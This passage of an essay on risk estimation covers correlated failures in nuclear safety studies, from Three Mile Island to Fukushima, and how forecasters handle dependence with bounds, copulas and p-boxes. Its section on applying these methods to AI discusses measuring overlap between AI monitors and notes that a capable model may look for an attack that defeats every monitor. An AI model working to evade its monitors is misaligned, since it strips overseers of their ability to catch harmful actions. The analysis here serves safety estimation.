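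On the broad count, core damage was more than ten times as frequent as predicted, and chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap. But the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different weaknesses. American reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years, so their single meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is weak evidence that the study was wrong.

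Counting sites instead of reactors is one way to deal with a shared cause, such as the tsunami that led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. The last column assumes that accidents are independent, so the first two rows overstate the evidence against the prediction. *Time to refocus Asias nuclear debate* (2014) counts sites and uses a more modest standard, a safety goal that allows one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. That goal implies about 1.5 accidents over the whole 15,000 reactor-years. The actual count of three is higher, but the difference could be bad luck. Applying the goal to the 438 reactors in use in early 2011 would give about three accidents a century, which looks close to the record, but the world had far fewer reactors in earlier decades.

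A risk model may also omit the shared cause. The US National Academies report that, before the Fukushima accident, risk assessments for Japanese nuclear plants covered only one reactor at a time and only faults that began inside the plant. Correcting for correlated pump failures could not have revealed the risk that a tsunami would disable several reactors. Lewis and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 1978, when they doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

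The study was better at identifying which kinds of accident mattered. It found that small leaks, operators' mistakes and routine disturbances contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. All three causes played a part in the Three Mile Island accident six months later.

### Applying the nuclear methods to AI

An AI developer with several monitors that each miss one attack in 1,000 can estimate how much their misses overlap by running them on the same attacks. If the first monitor misses 100 of 100,000 attacks and the second misses 20 of those 100, the second monitor's factor in the multiplication is 20%, not 0.1%. But a capable model or a human attacker may search for an approach that defeats every monitor, so the overlap measured in ordinary tests could be much too low.

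AI accidents might also come in groups, as the Fukushima meltdowns did. A million copies of one model share its flaws, so a year without an accident is not a million independent successes. Rasmussen's team gave too narrow an error range even though they had failure data for many components and could study existing reactors. Forecasters of AI catastrophe know less about their subject, and they have no operating record comparable to nuclear power's 15,000 reactor-years to use in correcting their estimates.

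### The extra numbers

Every method except bounds requires the forecaster to estimate more numbers. For a chain of four steps, the requirements are roughly as follows.

| Method | What the forecaster has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Assume independence | 4 probabilities |
| Fréchet bounds | The same 4 probabilities |
| Three scenarios | 12 probabilities for the steps, plus the scenarios' own probabilities |
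| Network in which each step depends on all earlier ones | 15 probabilities |
| Copula | 4 distributions, 6 correlations and the type of copula |

The 2022 network replaced Carlsmith's six probabilities with about 30, not counting those that logic fixed at zero. Some concerned questions few people have considered, such as how much anyone would want an AI they know is uncontrollable but believe has good goals. People have even less intuition for correlations, and Iskandar notes that methods for getting them from experts are underdeveloped.

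P-boxes can also be hard to compute for large models. Twenty uncertain factors with five slices each make about 95 trillion combinations, so an analyst has to work with a sample of them.

Assuming independence to avoid these estimates is itself a guess that every correlation is zero. Iskandar argues that analysts should defend independence like any other assumption instead of treating it as a "convenient default". In the pump example, suppose the true β is 20%. An engineer who guesses 5% underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of four, while one who assumes independence underestimates it by a factor of 200. A rough guess is much better than assuming independence in that case, because there is only one extra number and the direction of its effect is obvious. With 30 extra numbers, some of which raise the answer while others lower it, a forecaster may not know whether the more elaborate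 model is more accurate.
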